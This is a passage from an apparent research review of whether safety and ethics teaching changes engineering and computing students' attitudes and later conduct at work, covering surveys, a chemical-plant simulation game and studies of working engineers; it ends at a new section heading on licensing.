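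The later study does not overturn Cech's. The researchers did not repeat her three career questions, two of which produced the biggest falls, so they could not test whether those declines were peculiar to her sample. They also had no comparison group outside engineering, and 70 per cent of the original students missed at least one of the later surveys. These students had started with scores similar to the others', but their scores could have changed differently afterwards.

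The later study is more informative about safety itself. In all three surveys, students rated health and safety highest of seven considerations in engineering work, ahead of technical and ethical considerations, and rated social considerations lowest. By the fourth year, more students rejected the statement that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. More also rejected the idea that risky uses of new technologies are entirely the users' responsibility, the opposite of what one would expect if students were learning to blame people for their own misfortunes.

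These answers are encouraging, but like most questionnaire answers they cost the students nothing.

Howland and colleagues also gave the students an eight-question test of ethical knowledge and judgement, and the average score rose from 5.6 to 5.9. One question shows why a higher score need not mean more concern for the public. In it, a consultant discovers that a planned paper plant could contaminate groundwater far more severely than previously estimated, and her client tells her not to mention this in a presentation to the county commission. Students got the mark for saying that she should end her contract, but not for saying that she should share the finding at the presentation.

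Other results are just as mixed. Howland and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 450 students at 18 US institutions took a survey twice, two years apart. By the second survey, the students reasoned better about ethical problems and volunteered more, but they had learned little about engineering ethics and were more likely to cheat.

Wilson and Bowen (2025) plan a closer replication, described in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*. They intend to survey engineering students every year at five California State University campuses, starting in autumn 2025, with the same rating questions that Cech used. Half of the system's undergraduates receive federal grants for students from lower-income families, and only about a fifth are white. If the surveyed students' concern also falls, Cech's result will be harder to dismiss as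 peculiar to privileged colleges. But the plan has no comparison group outside engineering, and students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2025 will not graduate until 2029.

### Who chooses which degree

Students in different branches of engineering already differ when they arrive. Canney and Bielefeldt, two engineering education researchers, surveyed civil, environmental and mechanical engineering students at five US institutions about social responsibility, which they define as a feeling of obligation to help others, both personally and professionally. They surveyed 1,000 students at the start of an academic year and 698 at the end. According to a summary by Howland and colleagues, environmental engineering students had the most positive attitudes and mechanical engineering students the least. The gaps between the three branches were widest among first-years. Women scored higher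 than men, although this difference was generally smaller among final-year and graduate students.

This makes it hard to interpret surveys that compare majors at a single point in time, including the one that asks most directly about system safety. For that survey, reported in *Precursory elements of safety culture*, Panik, Nazemi and colleagues (2024) asked 316 engineering students at the Georgia Institute of Technology about their attitudes to safety and what they had learned about it. Most thought engineering safety was important, but their knowledge varied widely, and attitudes were more negative in some majors than in others.

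In Safety+Health's *On Research*, an interview about the survey, one of the researchers said that computing students had a "distinctly less positive view" of safety's importance than other students and knew distinctly less about it. Students in some other fields, including aerospace, seemed more interested in safety and had received more education in it. The researcher suggested that a history of large accidents in such fields might explain their students' interest, and that computing students might see safety as an obstacle to efficiency.

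Teaching may not be the reason aerospace students care about safety. Teenagers who find plane crashes fascinating may choose aerospace, and a department full of such students may offer more courses on safety. Georgia Tech could also be a special case. It has run the system safety course described earlier, and Joseph Saleh co-wrote both the survey and the paper on that course. Aerospace students at a university without such a course might answer more like other students.

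Panik and colleagues also used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. For example, if students who agree that safety slows a project down also tend to agree that it is somebody else's job, both answers may come from one underlying attitude. The researchers identified six such attitudes, which they offer as a guide for designing better questionnaires. The researcher in the interview said the team had since thought of other ways to ask about attitudes, so the number may change.

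It is also unclear how much the attitudes matter. The same researcher called the relationship between attitudes, safety culture and safety outcomes "quite muddled". In *Work-in-Progress*, a paper about a new online safety course at Purdue, Jaiswal, Nanda and Sharifuzzaman (2026) write, by contrast, that research consistently links attitudes with behaviour and outcomes. Yet they also cite studies of university laboratories in which students had positive attitudes to safety but did not behave as if they understood the risks.

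### Computing students and everyone else

A larger survey at Georgia Tech compared computing students with the rest of the university. In *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students*, Kreth, Schiff and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 982 students who were about to graduate or had just graduated, 184 of them in computing. They adapted Canney and Bielefeldt's questionnaire to suit any subject.

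The widest gap was on a scale that measures how strongly people feel that their professional skills give them a duty to help others. Computing students averaged 4.84 out of 7, against 5.28 for the whole sample. Gender accounts for some of this gap, since 70 per cent of the computing students were men and men scored lower than women. After adjusting for gender, ethnicity and whether students were the first in their family to attend college, engineering students still scored 0.36 points higher than computing students, and science students 0.79 points higher.

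The averages differ clearly between majors, but a student's major is a poor guide to that student's own score. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores on this scale. The average computing student also scored well above the midpoint of 4, so computing students generally do care about whether they hurt people.

Only 9 per cent of the students Georgia Tech invited ended up in the analysis, and those most interested in social responsibility may have been more likely to respond. Kreth and colleagues surveyed each student only once, near graduation, so they could not tell whether computing courses had lowered the scores or students had arrived with them, though they think self-selection may play a significant role. The questions were about helping people and solving social problems, so a student who felt little duty to volunteer his skills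 could still be very careful with the software in a pill dispenser.

Both surveys took place at Georgia Tech, so their agreement is weaker evidence about computing students in general than agreement between surveys at different universities would be. However, Kreth and colleagues offer a reason to expect the pattern elsewhere. An engineer's serious mistake may cause a bridge to collapse in front of witnesses, whereas the harm from software is often slower and harder to see, and even the programmers may not connect it with their own work.

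### "Really odd" questions

Cech studied both electrical engineering and sociology as an undergraduate. She told NSPE that when she raised questions about access and equality from her sociology classes in her engineering classes, her professor and classmates found them "really odd". This is one person's memory, but it shows how a class can discourage a subject without anyone forbidding it. Wilson and Bowen cite earlier research in which some aerospace undergraduates recognised unethical practices in their industry but excused them as necessary or justifiable.

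Kreth and colleagues report that teachers' lack of interest in teaching ethics, or of preparation for it, seems to be a barrier in both engineering and computing. A lecturer who wants to discuss hazards but has never analysed one needs training and good examples, but a lecturer who thinks the subject belongs in another department may ignore both. At the construction safety meetings described earlier, organised by the National Academy of Construction (NAC), participants suggested starting from what motivates teachers and avoiding new demands on their time.

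Universities often put ethics in a separate class that may meet once a week for a semester. Cech thinks this confirms students' impression that ethics is not part of real engineering. She would rather have lecturers add questions about public welfare to ordinary technical homework and exams, and mark the answers. In the problem about the shelf bracket, lecturers could then ask who might be underneath when it fails, and what the designer should do about it. This would take little time in a crowded timetable, but lecturers would have to know what a good answer looks like.

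## Does safety teaching change decisions or only stated beliefs?

A student who writes well about public welfare in her homework may decide differently when a plant is behind schedule. In 2013, staff at the Williams Olefins petrochemical plant in Louisiana changed the set-up of a process without completing the safety paperwork normally required. The explosion that followed killed two people and injured 167. *Authentic process safety decisions in an engineering ethics context* (Stransky, Bodnar et al., 2020) points out that the right course was clear at many stages, but the staff still didn't take it. *Faculty Perceptions of Process Safety Judgment Criteria* (Miskioğlu, Bodnar et al., 2024) argues that chemical engineering courses concentrate on safe design and do little to prepare students for judgements under this kind of pressure.

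Some of these researchers have compared what students say about a crisis with how they handle one in a simulated plant. Students sounded more public-spirited on paper than in the simulation. But the largest comparison covers the reasons students considered important, not their decisions, and the most detailed evidence on decisions comes from three students.

### A hurricane on paper

The written test is the Engineering Process Safety Research Instrument (EPSRI), a set of five dilemmas that takes about 45 minutes. In one, the student plays an engineer at a chemical plant in the suburbs of a major city as a severe hurricane approaches. If the plant floods, it could explode. The student can ask for volunteers to stay and help protect the plant during the storm, or rely on its construction to withstand it. Volunteers could get hurt, but an empty plant could endanger the whole neighbourhood. The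 student can also answer "can't decide".

Students rate how much various considerations affected their decision, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). The decision itself is not scored. The researchers average the ratings for each of three kinds of concern from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. "Pre-conventional" reasoning is about a person's own interests, "conventional" reasoning is about the people around them, and "post-conventional" reasoning is about the wider public or the environment. In the hurricane dilemma, for example, the risk to employees using unfamiliar equipment is a conventional concern, and the risk to surrounding communities is a post-conventional one.

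### Fifteen days in charge of a plant

In the computer game *Contents Under Pressure*, the player manages a chemical plant for 15 simulated days. The researchers developed it with Filament Games. Its story draws on the 2017 flooding of the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, during Hurricane Harvey. The player deals with three employees, a plant manager, a safety supervisor and an adopted daughter at home, and answers each request by picking one of two replies.

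Four meters track time, safety, reputation and productivity. When heavy rain threatens the plant, the player's boss asks whether to prepare for flooding or meet the production quota. Preparing could raise the safety meter but will hurt productivity. If any meter falls too low, the player gets a failure and that meter resets to halfway. The player also occasionally rates how relevant a piece of information is, and the researchers sort these ratings into the same three kinds of concern.

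In autumn 2019, 148 final-year chemical engineering students at three US universities took the written test at the start of term and then played the game as homework over three weeks. The researchers used only the hurricane dilemma for the test because it was closest to the game's story.

| Kind of concern | Average rating, written test | Average rating, game |
|---|---|---|
| Own interests | 3.66 | 3.88 |
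| People close by | 3.91 | 4.13 |
| Public and environment | 4.64 | 4.28 |

Students' ratings for the public and the environment were 0.84 standard deviations lower in the game than on the written test, a large difference. The gap between those ratings and ratings for students' own interests shrank from 0.98 points on the test to 0.40 in the game. Stransky and colleagues think students realised that the test was about ethics and gave the answers they thought were right, then forgot about this once they were absorbed in the game. Still, concern for the public ranked highest in both.

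There are other possible explanations. Everyone took the test first, so some of the difference could come from the order or from a term's teaching. The game also used a different rating scale, from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant". The researchers tried to account for differences in wording by comparing pairs of questions they considered nearly identical. On the pair about the public, the average rating fell from 4.78 to 4.08 among the 37 students who answered both. But the written version stated that an unattended plant could harm nearby communities, while the game's version asked whether exploding tanks could damage the neighbourhood. A student who doubted that the explosion would reach that far might give a low rating and still care a great deal about the neighbours.

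The paper doesn't report how many students asked for volunteers, or whether those students handled the storm differently in the game. The researchers disclose that they and their universities own the game jointly with Filament and could profit from it.

### When safety is already first

In *Impact of Immersive Training on Senior Chemical Engineering Students' Prioritization*, Stransky, Hill and colleagues (2021) asked 187 students to rank safety, productivity, budget, time and personal relationships before and after playing a game. Before the game, safety's average rank was 1.11, so at least 89 per cent of students put it first. Personal relationships ranked last, at 4.23.

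After the game, safety fell slightly and relationships rose a lot. This doesn't mean the game made students careless. Safety could hardly have risen further, and a player's score depends on keeping all four meters high, so someone who always chose safety could fail on productivity. Similarly, a player who stays late to impress the boss may miss dinner with their family. Students may have learned what the game rewards, or noticed pressures they had previously ignored.

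Nearly everyone ranks safety first, so the exercise can't distinguish a student who would shut down a leaking plant from one who would keep it running. It would be better to ask students how much production they would give up to fix a particular leak.

### Three students and a leaking valve

To look at decisions more directly, the researchers interviewed students about their priorities, had them play the game, and then showed them how their stated priorities compared with their decisions in the game. *MIND THE GAP! …between engineers’ process safety beliefs and behaviors* (Stransky, Ritz and colleagues) describes the method. The researchers piloted it with five students in spring 2022, and *Criteria Conundrum* (Ritz, Stransky and colleagues) reports the results of the three who finished.

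A student the researchers call Bradley ranked safety second of six priorities in his interview. In the game, where he made about 300 choices, it came fourth, behind relationships, production and leadership. Afterwards he recalled having put it first. The other two students ranked safety first in the interview, in the game and in their recollections. Bradley's case shows how someone can misjudge his own behaviour, but three students are too few to show how common this is.

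The rankings also depend on what the researchers count as a choice for safety. In one dilemma, a hurricane is approaching and an engineer asks whether to fix a leaking valve or prepare for the storm. The player can tell him to forget the leak and prepare, which counts as choosing production. It counts as choosing safety if the player instead tells him to fix the leak today because Darwin, the safety supervisor, has a direct line to the head of the plant.

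Yet preparing for a hurricane is also a safety measure. If students needed more detail, interviewers could add that the valve was leaking only steam and that nobody had started preparing for the storm. A careful engineer could reasonably deal with the storm first, while someone who only wanted to avoid trouble with the boss would fix the valve. One of the three students, Charlie, wanted to do both by assigning one or two people to the valve, but the game doesn't offer that option.

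Butler, Stransky and colleagues later reported in *Understanding Engineering Students' Approaches to Process Safety Judgements* that students' beliefs differed from their behaviour in the game "in some cases". They suggest a classroom exercise in which students record their priorities, play the game and discuss any differences between the two with classmates. This could be worthwhile even if the game is a poor predictor of behaviour at work.

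For *Process Safety Judgments* (2026), Butler-Morton and Bodnar analysed interviews in which 12 students and 15 practising engineers explained their answers to five such dilemmas. Students gave no real reason for 36 per cent of their answers, compared with 8 per cent for the engineers. Some students chose replies by their tone; one objected that a reply saying profit could wait sounded "a little sassy". The six students who had done internships or similar placements left answers unexplained about as often as the six who had not.

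The engineers were more likely than the students to mention what could go wrong or how to prevent a repeat. However, the scoring favoured the engineers, because its highest category was partly defined by drawing on past experience. The study is better evidence that students struggle to explain their judgements than that engineers make safer judgements.

### Can a game measure conduct at work?

The game does have some advantages over a questionnaire. Players have to commit to choices and live with the effects over 15 simulated days, while other people make demands on them. Two of the three students in the pilot thought their choices in the game represented them better than what they had said beforehand.

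But the game also gives players help that they wouldn't get at work. When they move the cursor over a reply, the meters that the reply will affect light up, though players can't see whether each meter will rise or fall. A hard-hat symbol shows them when a decision involves safety, whereas an engineer at work who skips a form to save time may never notice that it does.

Players also try to win. Charlie described letting one meter drop to rescue another that was close to failure. That could reflect how he would run a plant, or only how he plays games. If students choose replies by tone, as some did in the interviews, their choices may be a poor measure of their priorities.

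Stransky and colleagues consider the game more realistic than the written test, partly because students' ratings in it were closer to what Kohlberg's theory predicts for people their age. This evidence is indirect. A stronger test would be to have working engineers play and see whether engineers whose colleagues consider them careful choose differently from the rest. Researchers could also follow students into internships and record whether they report faults or question unsafe instructions. Until someone runs such a study, the game is best treated as a measure only of how people behave while playing it.

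### Before and after a course

Many course evaluations measure students' confidence rather than whether they get better at recognising hazards. *Assessing Embedded Process Safety Curriculum Within Core Chemical Engineering Courses* (Hirshfield and Barr, 2022) surveyed chemical engineering students in September 2018 and April 2019. Between the surveys, students worked through up to three modules on real accidents, which combined calculations with methods such as HAZOP.

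Fifty-two students completed the survey before the modules and 48 afterwards. As a group, their confidence did not change significantly on any of 17 tasks, such as identifying the hazards of a process. Second-year students became more confident on two tasks, but with 17 tasks and three year groups, chance alone would produce two or three such results.

Answers to open questions changed more. The share of students who mentioned safety among the first three topics they would research when developing a new process rose from 24 to 52 per cent. The share who listed it among their top three professional obligations rose from 64 to 85 per cent. Hirshfield and Barr give no effect sizes, but neither rise is likely to be due to chance. The open questions came before the ones about safety, so students had to think of safety themselves. But those who had taken the September survey may have remembered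 what it was about, and there was no comparison group.

Remembering to research safety is a useful first step, but it isn't the same as finding a hazard. The UC Davis exam scores described earlier come closer to measuring skill, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

For her dissertation, *From Theory to Practice* (2026), Butler-Morton studied a process safety course that used elements of cognitive apprenticeship, in which experts show learners how they think through a problem. Students got better at understanding different perspectives but still struggled to identify organisational pressures such as time and profit, which the game is meant to simulate. A student who can't see those pressures in a classroom exercise may not notice when they influence her own decisions.

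Purdue's new online safety course ends with a simulated warehouse in which students look for hazards such as blocked exits and overloaded shelves. Fixing each one costs money, so students have to decide what to fix first. Jaiswal and colleagues describe the course's design but did not set out to evaluate what students learned. They could do so by having students search one warehouse before the course and a different one afterwards, then comparing how many serious hazards the students found each time.

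### What a grounded fleet taught student pilots

In autumn 2024, Auburn University's flight school in Alabama grounded all 44 of its single-engine training aircraft for almost two months after engines lost power. Nearly all of them had contaminated fuel servos, the parts that control the flow of fuel to the engine. The grounding delayed students' training and cost the school a lot of money.

The school already surveyed its students every spring. *Effect of a Safety Event on Perceptions of Safety Culture* (Siao, Baughman and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 responses from before the grounding with 75 from the following spring. Six of 20 answers changed significantly, five for the better. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that safety was a core value of the programme rose from 3.56 to 4.06. Students also became more likely to think that managers cared about safety before an accident and would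 spend money on safety. These improvements were modest, at 0.36 to 0.43 standard deviations. Students became less confident that the school was committed to up-to-date equipment.

Siao and colleagues credit the managers' response for the improvement. This is plausible, because students saw the school accept a large cost to keep them safe, and managers kept them informed throughout. But most of the school's more than 600 flight students did not answer the survey, and those who did may have had stronger views. The survey also had no comparison school. First- and second-year students made up about half of the respondents in 2025, up from about a quarter in 2024. This probably explains little of the change, since younger and older students answered most questions similarly in 2025.

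Students seem to have learned something about their managers from the incident. The survey did not test whether they became better at spotting a failing engine or more willing to refuse a flight. The question that came closest to measuring behavior was how often they had felt pressured to fly an aircraft they believed was unsafe, and their answers barely changed. Students at a school that hid the problem might have learned the opposite lesson about management. Siao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students' views of safety at a flight school got worse during the COVID-19 pandemic.

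### How long the changes last

The best evidence that the game adds something to ordinary teaching comes from *A retrospective analysis on the impacts of an immersive digital environment* (Stransky, Bassett and colleagues, 2021). It compared 109 students who had received traditional process safety teaching with 181 who had also played the game. Both groups took the written test before and after, and the difference between them was statistically significant. But these were existing cohorts that may have differed in other ways, and the outcome was measured with the same written test, on which the team suspects students give the answers they think they should.

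In their later study of rankings, Stransky and colleagues wrote that this change was "limited to the duration of the immersion". They may have meant that the change faded when students stopped playing, or that its size depended on how long they played, but neither would be evidence of a lasting effect.

Teaching has therefore changed what students say about safety, including how they rank it, which reasons they consider important and whether they bring it up unprompted. There is weaker evidence that it makes them better at analyzing hazards when an instructor asks them to. None of these studies shows that teaching changes decisions at work. Researchers measured most of the changes by the end of the course or soon after the game, while Auburn's survey took place some months after the aircraft returned to service. The written test and the game both run online, so researchers could repeat them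 with the same students a year later at little cost.

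## Does what engineers learned as students last into working life?

Researchers have seldom followed engineering students into their careers, so most of the evidence on whether safety teaching lasts comes from asking working engineers what they remember of it. In the best survey of this kind, engineers who remembered learning about public welfare in their engineering classes were more likely to have acted on a concern at work. This may be because engineers who care about the public remember such classes better. In other studies, engineers say they learned more on the job than in class.

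### Two different thirds

An earlier study by Erin Cech found that students' concern for the public fell during college. For *Learning to prioritize the public good* (Cech and Finelli, 2024), she and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli surveyed a representative sample of practising US engineers to find out where engineers learn about their public welfare responsibilities and whether the training works.

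Engineers who had this training in engineering classes were more likely to understand their duty to protect public health and safety and to solve problems collectively. They were also more likely to think that social consequences and ethical responsibilities mattered in their own jobs, to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and to have acted on an issue that concerned them. Training in other parts of college, at work or in professional societies made comparatively little difference.

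In The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Cech and a doctoral student describe a sample of more than 500 engineers. Those who had received training during their education were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action. The article doesn't give the underlying rates. If 20 in every 100 untrained engineers had acted, for example, about 30 in every 100 trained engineers would have.

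Trained engineers were more likely to act partly because they were more likely to notice an issue, and people can act only on issues they have noticed. If both percentages cover everyone in the survey, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17 per cent more likely to do something about it (1.52 ÷ 1.30 = 1.17). Noticing would then account for most of the gap. An "ethical issue" could be anything from a falsified test to unfair treatment of a colleague, so we can't tell from these results whether trained engineers are better at finding hazards.

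Nearly a third of the engineers in the survey had never received any training in public welfare responsibilities, in college or since. Only about a third had received it in their undergraduate engineering programme, Cech says in the University of Michigan interview *Educating People-First Engineers*. Roughly another third must therefore have received it only elsewhere, such as at work.

Cech suggests that students take lessons within their own major as a sign that public welfare matters in the job. But companies have reasons to avoid training that might lead their engineers to question the work, and many engineers never join a professional society. She also reports that 17 per cent of the engineers had thought about leaving their job because of an ethical concern.

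### A phone camera and a dishonest boss

An earlier pilot used an invented problem instead of engineers' own histories. For *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli recruited 120 employed engineers through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. The engineers had finished their highest degree about nine years before, on average.

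Each engineer imagined working on a phone camera that recognises faces and discovering that the boss was falsifying data. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer one of four versions, in which the boss was lying about toxic materials in the camera, how well it worked on different skin tones, whether it complied with disability law, or how many people in the division had reported sexual harassment.

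The engineers then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table compares engineers who remembered each kind of undergraduate training with those who didn't, after adjusting for degree level, years since the degree, gender, race and birthplace. A negative number means trained engineers agreed less.

| Statement | Trained in ethical responsibilities | Trained in public welfare | Trained in consequences for society |
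|---|---|---|---|
| This issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00 | −0.86 | −0.76 |
| This happens all the time | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55 |
| Reporting it is outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| Colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

Only the top row and the −0.55 are statistically significant by the usual standard. The pilot therefore gives fairly clear evidence that engineers who remember such training are more likely to see the problem as part of their job, but only weak evidence that they are more comfortable reporting it. According to the abstract, trained engineers also felt better prepared, but the paper includes no results on preparedness.

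Because each engineer read a randomly chosen version, differences between the groups must come from either the subject of the lie or chance. Engineers who read about harassment data placed reporting 0.97 points further outside their comfort zone than those who read about toxic materials. For disability law, the difference was 0.64 points.

The training was not assigned at random, so the trained and untrained engineers may have differed in other ways. Varying the dilemma helps to show that the results don't depend on one particular story, but it doesn't remove those differences.

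### How memory and choice could produce the same results

Suppose 1,000 engineers attended the same lecture on public welfare, and it had no effect on any of them. Half of them care a great deal about public welfare. Of those 500, 250 remember the lecture years later, and 40 per cent have acted on a concern at work, whether or not they remember the lecture. Of the other 500, only 100 remember the lecture, and 10 per cent have acted on a concern.

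A researcher who asks about training would count 350 engineers as trained and 650 as untrained. About 31 per cent of the "trained" engineers have acted, compared with about 22 per cent of the rest. The lecture had no effect, yet it appears to have made people 46 per cent more likely to act, which is close to the figure from the national survey. Experience at work can also revive a memory, since an engineer who has reported a falsified test has a good reason to recall a lecture about one.

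Students also choose some of their courses. In *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (2025), Cech and Finelli describe an elective they taught to 16 students at the University of Michigan. They suspect it attracted students who were already more committed to public welfare than average. They argue that the changes they saw between the first and last day may therefore understate the course's effect, presumably because committed students have less room to improve. But the same self-selection would exaggerate the effect in a survey that compares engineers who took such a course with engineers who didn't.

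There is good reason to doubt that the national survey's results arose only because concerned engineers sought out more training and remembered it better. If that were the whole explanation, training in professional societies should also have looked effective, since engineers choose whether to join, but it didn't. Training at work is a weaker test of that explanation, because a company can make everyone attend and recent sessions are easy to remember. Too few engineers may also have trained with a society for the researchers to detect a difference. On balance, the survey is moderate evidence that engineering classes have some lasting effect, but a poor guide to its size.

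### Learning on a mine site

In *A Mixed Methods Exploration of Ethics and Equity in Early-Career Engineering Practice*, Agha, Atadero and Hedayati Mehdiabadi (2026) surveyed 184 US engineers with no more than five years' experience. The engineers credited workplace experience, including hands-on practice, training and mentoring, more than coursework for preparing them to deal with ethical problems, though they considered coursework moderately helpful. They may not be typical, because the researchers turned to a paid survey panel after automated responses interfered with an earlier version of the survey.

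The researchers measured different things, which may explain why this seems to contradict the national survey. Agha and her co-authors asked engineers what had prepared them, and a recent mentor is easier to credit than a lecture from years ago. Cech and Finelli compared engineers trained in different places. A junior engineer might learn little from a company's ethics course but a great deal from a senior colleague who stops an unsafe test.

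For *How and when do Engineers in the mining industry in Australia learn*, Gell, Male and colleagues (2021) interviewed six current and former students of the University of Western Australia. Two were students without industry placements, two were students who had done vacation work in mining, and two were working engineers.

Most of them had first heard of safety culture at university, but they described the teaching as "disconnected", "wishy-washy" or a formality. One student without a placement had studied the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil rig, and understood what had gone wrong, but couldn't see how it applied to someone who never expected to work offshore.

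The four people who had been on a mine site described moments that changed how they thought about safety. One student realised on her first walk around a site how many things there could injure her. Later she listened over the radio as colleagues responded to a casualty. A working engineer had met miners with missing fingers and an electrician with severe burns. All four now considered safety part of being an engineer, but the other two did not.

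Gell and colleagues conclude that engineers need an emotionally powerful experience before safety becomes part of their professional identity. Six interviews can suggest this but not establish it. The four interviewees with site experience may have differed from the rest in other ways, and people naturally describe a change of mind through its most dramatic moment.

Engineers can also pick up bad habits at work. The student who couldn't relate to Piper Alpha had worked for an air-conditioning installer, where people who found gaps in safety documents kept quiet to avoid more paperwork. The student described pressure to "sweep it under the rug" but wanted to do better. In a 2001 survey that Gell and colleagues cite, 44 per cent of workers in Western Australian mining said they took short cuts to meet production pressures.

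Site experience mostly teaches people about dangers to themselves and their workmates, which may not help them foresee how a product could hurt a stranger. The other student without a placement thought safety was "more to do with stuff" than with people. Gell and colleagues call this definition limited, and the student did dismiss heat stress as irrelevant. But system safety does require engineers to think about how the "stuff" is designed, and walking around a mine may not teach them that.

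### Computing graduates at work

Al-Saggaf, Burmeister and Schwartz (2017), in *Qualifications and ethics education*, surveyed 2,315 computing professionals in Australia, who said that ethics education had helped them slightly in recognising and addressing problems at work. Respondents with qualifications in other fields reported more influence than those with computing degrees. Support for ethics education was stronger in follow-up interviews with 43 professionals.

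They also describe earlier Australian studies with discouraging results. In one, graduates who had worked for at least 18 months said nothing they had studied, including a final-year ethics subject, had prepared them for the dilemmas they faced. In another, a survey of 351 professionals, those with computing qualifications were more likely than others to do what they were told even when they considered it ethically dubious.

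One reason may be that courses covered the wrong problems. They typically taught privacy, security, cybercrime and intellectual property. Professionals were concerned about privacy and intellectual property too, but they also worried a lot about cutting quality to meet deadlines, making false promises and conflicts of interest. Learning about copyright, for example, doesn't prepare a programmer for a manager who wants to ship a pill dispenser before anyone has tested what happens when the Wi-Fi drops out.

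Lecturers at the University of Toronto have put short ethics modules into ordinary computer science courses. In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether these modules help students during work experience in industry or research. They concluded that the modules can have a positive effect, but want further studies. According to the summary of the results in Tran and Fiesler (2024), *It's Not Exactly Meant to Be Realistic*, students who had taken the modules were more sensitive to ethical issues and more likely to report meeting one at work, but fewer than half said the training had explicitly helped them deal with it. In the US engineering survey, too, the difference seemed to lie more in noticing problems than in acting on them.

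The effect of a single module may fade quickly. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Horton's group that measured students' interest in ethics and confidence in handling ethical issues. Scores rose after a module, fell between semesters, and returned to their earlier level after another module. If attitudes slip within months, one lecture is unlikely to sustain them for nine years unless something at work reinforces them. However, the scores measured only attitudes, and students might retain a practised skill such as HAZOP for longer.

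Class projects could provide that practice, but Tran and Fiesler found that they seldom do. They held focus groups with 29 students from 11 project teams at the University of Colorado Boulder. Ethics played a very small part in the teams' work. Many students saw no point in considering harm because only their lecturer and a few classmates would use the software.

Abdalla and colleagues studied how people choose where to apply for a job, the first big career decision many graduates make. They surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all of whom had received some ethics teaching. On average, respondents ranked pay first among six listed considerations and ethical concerns last. Some had applied to a company involved in a practice that troubled them. When the researchers pointed this out, only 55 per cent of this group said they were now less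 likely to apply there.

These answers don't show that the teaching failed, because the study has no comparison group of students who went without it. Students may also care about ethics but need a job more. One wrote of accepting an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The researchers asked about military work, exploitative labour, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not about accidents. They examined ethics syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities. In class, most of the students may never have discussed the kind of choice they were now making.

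### Obstetricians and where they trained

According to the theory of imprinting, people are unusually open to influence at the start of a career, when they pick up the habits of those around them, and they keep many of these habits after moving elsewhere. An engineer who starts at a careful mining company would still check the isolation switch ten years later at a careless one, and someone who starts at the air-conditioning installer might still hide gaps in the paperwork after leaving.

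To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of a person's first workplace from that of the current one. In medicine, they can compare doctors who do the same job now but trained in different places. After medical school, American doctors spend several years in a residency, treating patients under supervision. In 2009, Asch, Nicholson and colleagues published a study of obstetricians, *Evaluating obstetrical residency programs using patient outcomes*.

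Asch and colleagues studied 4,124 physicians from 107 residency programmes, or 43 per cent of the accredited programmes in the United States. According to *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, they could rank the programmes by how often graduates' patients had maternal complications.

This design is much stronger than asking engineers about their training. Where a doctor trained is on record, so the comparison doesn't depend on memory, and the outcome is what happened to patients instead of what doctors say they would do.

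The study of 107 programmes was observational, and the best programmes can choose the best applicants, who might have had fewer complications wherever they trained. Graduates of different programmes may also work in hospitals with healthier or sicker patients, which researchers can adjust for only in part. The ranking means little unless the gaps between programmes are larger than chance would produce. This was the only one of the review's 97 studies that linked doctors' training to the results of their later care, and the reviewers couldn't say with certainty whether some residencies produce better doctors than others.

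A residency consists of years of real work alongside experienced colleagues, so it resembles an engineer's first job more than a university lecture. If the effects of a residency last, that is a reason to care about where graduates start work, but it is weak evidence about whether the effects of a course on public welfare would last as well.

### What an engineering study would need

An engineering version would start with university course records, rather than graduates' memories, to determine who had been trained. It would also need to compare groups that students hadn't chosen for themselves. Chemical engineering could provide such groups, because departments began requiring process safety courses in different years. Researchers could compare the last class before a course became compulsory with the first class after it, then subtract any change over the same period at departments that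 had kept their old curriculum.

Suppose graduates of one department find 40 per cent of the serious hazards in a test design before the change and 50 per cent after it. If the figure at the other departments rises from 40 to 46 per cent over the same period, the course probably added about four percentage points, not ten.

Choosing what to measure is harder in engineering than in obstetrics. An obstetrician delivers many babies and hospitals record the complications, but an engineer may never be involved in a serious accident, and dozens of people may share responsibility for one design. Researchers could instead give engineers an unfamiliar design five or ten years after graduation and count the hazards each engineer finds, using assessors who don't know where the engineers studied.

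That would measure skill, but not whether engineers speak up when they have something to lose. For that, researchers would need employers' records of who reported a fault or stopped a test. More reports could mean either a more careful engineer or a more dangerous plant, so it would be best to compare people who work at the same site. This would also help separate the influence of early training from that of the current workplace.

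The study would have to be large. If 20 per cent of untrained engineers report a fault during the study, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent among trained engineers. They would need still more if classmates tend to behave alike. Cech and Finelli studied just over 500 engineers in total.

Researchers would also have to trace graduates who no longer work as engineers. A survey of employed engineers misses anyone who left the profession over a safety concern, and those people may have taken their training more seriously than those who stayed.

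## What did professional licensing require, and why is software mostly outside it?

An engineering licence is a state's permission to offer engineering services to the public, and the state can withdraw it from someone who practises badly. In the United States, a licence usually requires an accredited degree, two examinations and four years of work experience, so licensing can influence what engineers learn long before they apply. But most American engineers never need a licence, because the law exempts people who work for a company. That exemption covers nearly everyone who writes software, and a licensing examination for software engineers was discontinued because few people took it.

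### Bad maps in Wyoming

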